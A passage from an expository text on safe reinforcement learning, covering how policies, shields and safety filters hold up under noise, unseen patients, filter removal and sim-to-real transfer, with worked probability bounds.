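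Ten of the 12 policies failed this test before anything had changed:

| Algorithm | Ant | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.1% | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| TRPO | 99.9% | 19.7% | 12.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 80.9% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 4.6% | 2.9% |

TRPO-Lagrangian passed with the ant and the point robot but narrowly failed with the car, where the upper bound was 5.1%. PPO completed the car task in all 10,000 episodes, so its 19.5% comes entirely from episodes that broke the cost limit.

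For the car, GS and colleagues then set mass and friction each to 75%, 100% or 125% of normal, in all nine combinations. All four policies failed in every combination, for a total of 36 tests, but the changes in mass and friction were rarely the reason. PPO's failure rate stayed between 18% and 22%, and TRPO-Lagrangian's between 4.6% and 5.3%. PPO-Lagrangian's failure rate changed most, from about 18% at low friction to 11% at high friction.

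Sensor noise raised the failure rate far more. With random noise of 5% of their range added to the car's readings, TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate rose from 4.6% to 74%. Its mean reward also fell from 23.4 to $-0.8$, so a developer who tested with noise would have seen the problem in either number. The same level of noise on the actions made no clear difference. TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate with action noise was 4.4%, which passes, but this was probably luck. The standard error is 0.2 percentage points, and another set of episodes without any change gave 4.8%.

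Noise also changed which policy was best. With 10% noise on both the sensors and the actions of the point robot, TRPO failed in 38% of episodes, PPO in 48%, TRPO-Lagrangian in 68% and PPO-Lagrangian in 79%. The two Lagrangian policies had been the most reliable without noise, so choosing the policy that most often met the specification in training conditions would have meant deploying one of the two least reliable.

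Mean reward would have predicted reliability under heavy noise better here. With only slight action noise, TRPO earned 27.0, PPO 26.5, TRPO-Lagrangian 21.7 and PPO-Lagrangian 11.1, and their reliability under heavy noise followed the same order. This may be a coincidence, since there are only four policies, each from a single training run.

A shift can also make a policy more reliable. When every command to the car took effect five steps late, PPO's failure rate dropped from 19.5% to 12.4%.

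### Unseen patients

In medicine, the dynamics differ from one patient to the next. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) compared eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, using them to train controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. For each type of diabetes and age group, they trained each controller on a single patient and then tested it on others without further training. The patients differed in ways the controller couldn't observe, such as their sensitivity to insulin.

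The controllers were supposed to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80% of the time and keep a risk index, which penalises dangerous lows and highs, below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on average for the training patients, but none of those seven met either limit on average for unseen patients. Their average time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%, and their risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6.

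These are averages, so they don't show how many individual patients were outside the limits. The evaluation episodes also lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training, which may explain part of the decline.

The ranking of the algorithms carried over to unseen patients much better than their compliance with the limits did. Spearman's rank correlation between the results on training patients and unseen patients was 0.95 for time in range and 0.71 for the risk index. CUP, the algorithm with the most time in range on training patients, also had the most on unseen patients. These results support the practical view of value estimates fairly well, because a developer could have used the training results to choose an algorithm, but would have been wrong to conclude that the chosen controller was safe enough.

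Kwon and colleagues then added a shield. It takes the policy's top-ranked doses, combines each with every possible meal size, and uses a second neural network to predict the patient's glucose. If the prediction is too low or too high, the shield makes that recommendation less likely. If glucose falls below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and requires carbohydrates, whatever the prediction.

The shield helped most algorithms, though not equally. For people with type 2 diabetes who use a pump, it raised time in range by 14 percentage points with PPO-Lagrangian, to 93%, and by almost as much with CPO, to 95%. Of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, the number that met both limits rose from 2 to 14. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse. Its large insulin corrections pushed glucose too low, the recommended food pushed it up again, and the cycle repeated.

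The shield's theoretical guarantee depends on how accurately the network predicts glucose. The shield looks for actions that keep predicted glucose above 80 mg/dL, 10 above the medical limit. If the network overestimates glucose by more than 10 with probability at most $\alpha$, an action that passes the check keeps the patient above 70 over the prediction horizon with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee applies to one decision at a time. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and 100 decisions, the error bounds add up to 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the whole episode.

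In simulation, the network's average error over two hours was 2.8 mg/dL, within the margin of 10. However, Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. The shield makes risky actions less likely but does not rule them out. It also suspends its predictions while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because it tended to overreact to small errors in that range.

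### Interventions that end with training

A shield that stays on during deployment is in effect part of the policy. If it operates only during training, the training results come from a different system than the one deployed.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) study simulated walking and running robots with a separate recovery controller. The controller takes over whenever the robot moves too far from a safe posture, and returns control once the robot is stable. The training return therefore reflects the policy and the recovery controller together, not the policy alone. They prove that the gap between the combined return and the policy's own return shrinks as the region in which the policy acts alone grows. They assume that the recovery controller will remain active in deployment, in which case the combined return is the relevant one.

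If the controller will be removed in deployment, the training records still give a lower bound on how often the policy will meet its specification. A frozen policy behaves the same with or without the controller until the first intervention, so alone it must succeed at least as often as training episodes both avoid intervention and succeed. Suppose the controller intervenes in 10% of the cart's episodes and prevents a crash in 95% of those, while the other episodes all succeed. The recorded success rate is 99.5%, but the cart alone is only guaranteed 90%, so its failure rate could be 20 times the recorded rate.

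Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, measured the effect of removing a robot's safety filter. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with a filter that checks every command before the robot carries it out. If a command would leave the robot unable to stop without hitting something, the filter changes it as little as necessary. They compared their method with three others on the training maps, with each method's own filter on and off.

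| Method | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| SEA-Nav | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| CBF-CF | 90.1% | 76.6% |
| CBF-RL | 84.8% | 84.3% |

SAFTER failed in 4.9% of episodes without its filter, compared with 0.3% with it. CBF-CF, whose filter considers only the robot's current clearance, lost 13.5 percentage points without it and dropped from third place to last. A developer who compared the policies with their filters on would have preferred CBF-CF to CBF-RL, even though CBF-RL was better without them.

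SAFTER's policy probably depends less on its filter because it can adapt to the filter's corrections during training. The learning algorithm makes this possible by calculating how a change in the proposed command would alter the filtered one. When Cinun and Hu replaced that calculation with a crude approximation but left the filter unchanged, success on the most unfamiliar maps fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

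### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) described a failure that no test under training conditions can detect. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, and rewarded it for collecting a coin that always lay at the far right end of the level. In test levels with the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

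The reward was correct, unlike the faulty rewards discussed earlier. The goals "collect the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour in every training level. An agent pursuing either goal therefore earns the same return and has the same satisfaction probability on those levels, however many of them the developer tests.

The agent ignored the coin less often when a small share of the training levels placed the coin randomly. Such levels also expose the problem in tests. If 2% of levels have the coin off the agent's usual path, an agent that only runs to the end fails in about 20 of 1,000 episodes. Designers can add this variation only if they realise that the coin's position might matter.

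### How well simulators predict robots

Training results sometimes transfer to real machines. For *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a laboratory to build a virtual copy and tested nine navigation policies in both the copy and the real room. With the simulator settings from a competition that year, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The policies had learned to slide along walls after a collision, which was possible in the simulator but not for the real robot. After the researchers tuned the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

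Kadian and colleagues' result supports using a tuned simulator to compare policies but not to predict their real success rates, because a high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated and real rates agree.

In their 2026 experiments, Cinun and Hu ran several of their methods on a real four-legged robot, with 30 trials on each of two maps. For the four methods in the table above, the correlation between success on the training maps and average success on the real maps is 0.93. SAFTER did best in both settings. But with filters on, success rates ranged from 85% to nearly 100% in training and only from 32% to 75% on the robot.

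SAFTER's large lead accounts for much of the correlation. The other three methods averaged between 32% and 37% success on the robot, too close to rank after 60 trials each. Their order also depended on the map. CBF-RL was second-best on one map, with 63% success, but failed all 30 trials on the other.

Cinun and Hu also used three new simulated maps, each less like the training maps than the one before. On the intermediate map, which had narrower passages, the success rates of five methods had a correlation above 0.99 with their real success rates, and were closer to them. SAFTER succeeded 89% of the time on this map and 75% on the robot. The correlation was 0.86 on the map most like the training maps and 0.73 on the one least like them, where SEA-Nav failed every time despite its 91% success in training. Making a simulator harder therefore doesn't always make it more predictive, and nobody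 could have known before the real trials that the intermediate map would predict best.

### Guarantees that extend to new conditions

A developer who has measured a policy's violation rate may want to modify the policy without repeating the whole test. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, give a bound for this case. Let $p_b$ be the violation rate of the tested base policy $\pi_b$, and suppose that the new policy $\pi$ never makes any action more than $\alpha$ times as likely:

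$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} \le \alpha \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

If the environment is the same, only the policy factors in an episode's probability differ, so no episode of $H$ steps can become more than $\alpha^H$ times as likely. Adding up all the episodes that violate the specification gives

$$p_\pi \le \alpha^H p_b.$$

Suppose the base policy completed 1,000 episodes without a violation, so that $p_b$ is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. With 200 steps and $\alpha = 1.01$, the new policy's violation rate is at most 2.2%. With $\alpha = 1.05$, the multiplier $\alpha^{200}$ exceeds 17,000, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it useless. The base policy also has to act somewhat randomly, because the ratio becomes infinite if the new policy takes an action that the base policy never takes.

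The same argument covers a change in the dynamics if no transition is more than $\beta$ times as likely in deployment as in training. The violation rate then rises by a factor of at most $\beta^H$. For $\beta = 1.001$ and 200 steps, a rate of 0.3% becomes at most 0.37%, whereas the total variation bound with $e = 0.001$ allows 18.4%. The ratio bound is much tighter because it assumes more, including that nothing can happen in deployment that was impossible in training. It therefore doesn't apply if, for example, the brakes can fail in deployment but not in the simulator.

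Robust shielding, the subject of the paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues that defines bad prefixes, accounts in advance for uncertainty about transition probabilities. An ordinary shield for a probabilistic specification relies on one set of these probabilities, whereas a robust shield is designed for the worst case within a range of possible values.

Suppose the cart crashes whenever its brakes fail, and at most 3% of deliveries may end in a crash. In the simulator, the brakes have a 0.1% chance of failing each time the cart brakes hard, but the engineers believe the real chance could be as high as 1%. An ordinary shield uses the simulator's figure and allows 30 hard stops per delivery, while a robust shield uses the 1% figure and allows three. If the true chance is 0.8%, a cart that makes every hard stop it is allowed crashes in 21% of deliveries with the ordinary shield and in 2.4%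 with the robust one.

The robust guarantee holds only while the true probability of failure stays within the assumed range. If wear raises that probability to 2%, three hard stops lead to a crash in 5.9% of deliveries, almost twice the limit. A wider range would have included 2%, but then the shield would have permitted only one hard stop, and the cart might no longer finish its deliveries on time.

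Shields also need a sufficiently accurate estimate of the current state and a sufficiently accurate model of how the machine moves. Cinun and Hu prove that their filter keeps the robot safe in a simplified model, where the robot has only a position and a heading and moves continuously. The actual robot receives new commands ten times a second, sees no further than five metres and can fall over. In simulation, it failed in 38.6% of episodes on the least familiar map with the filter on.
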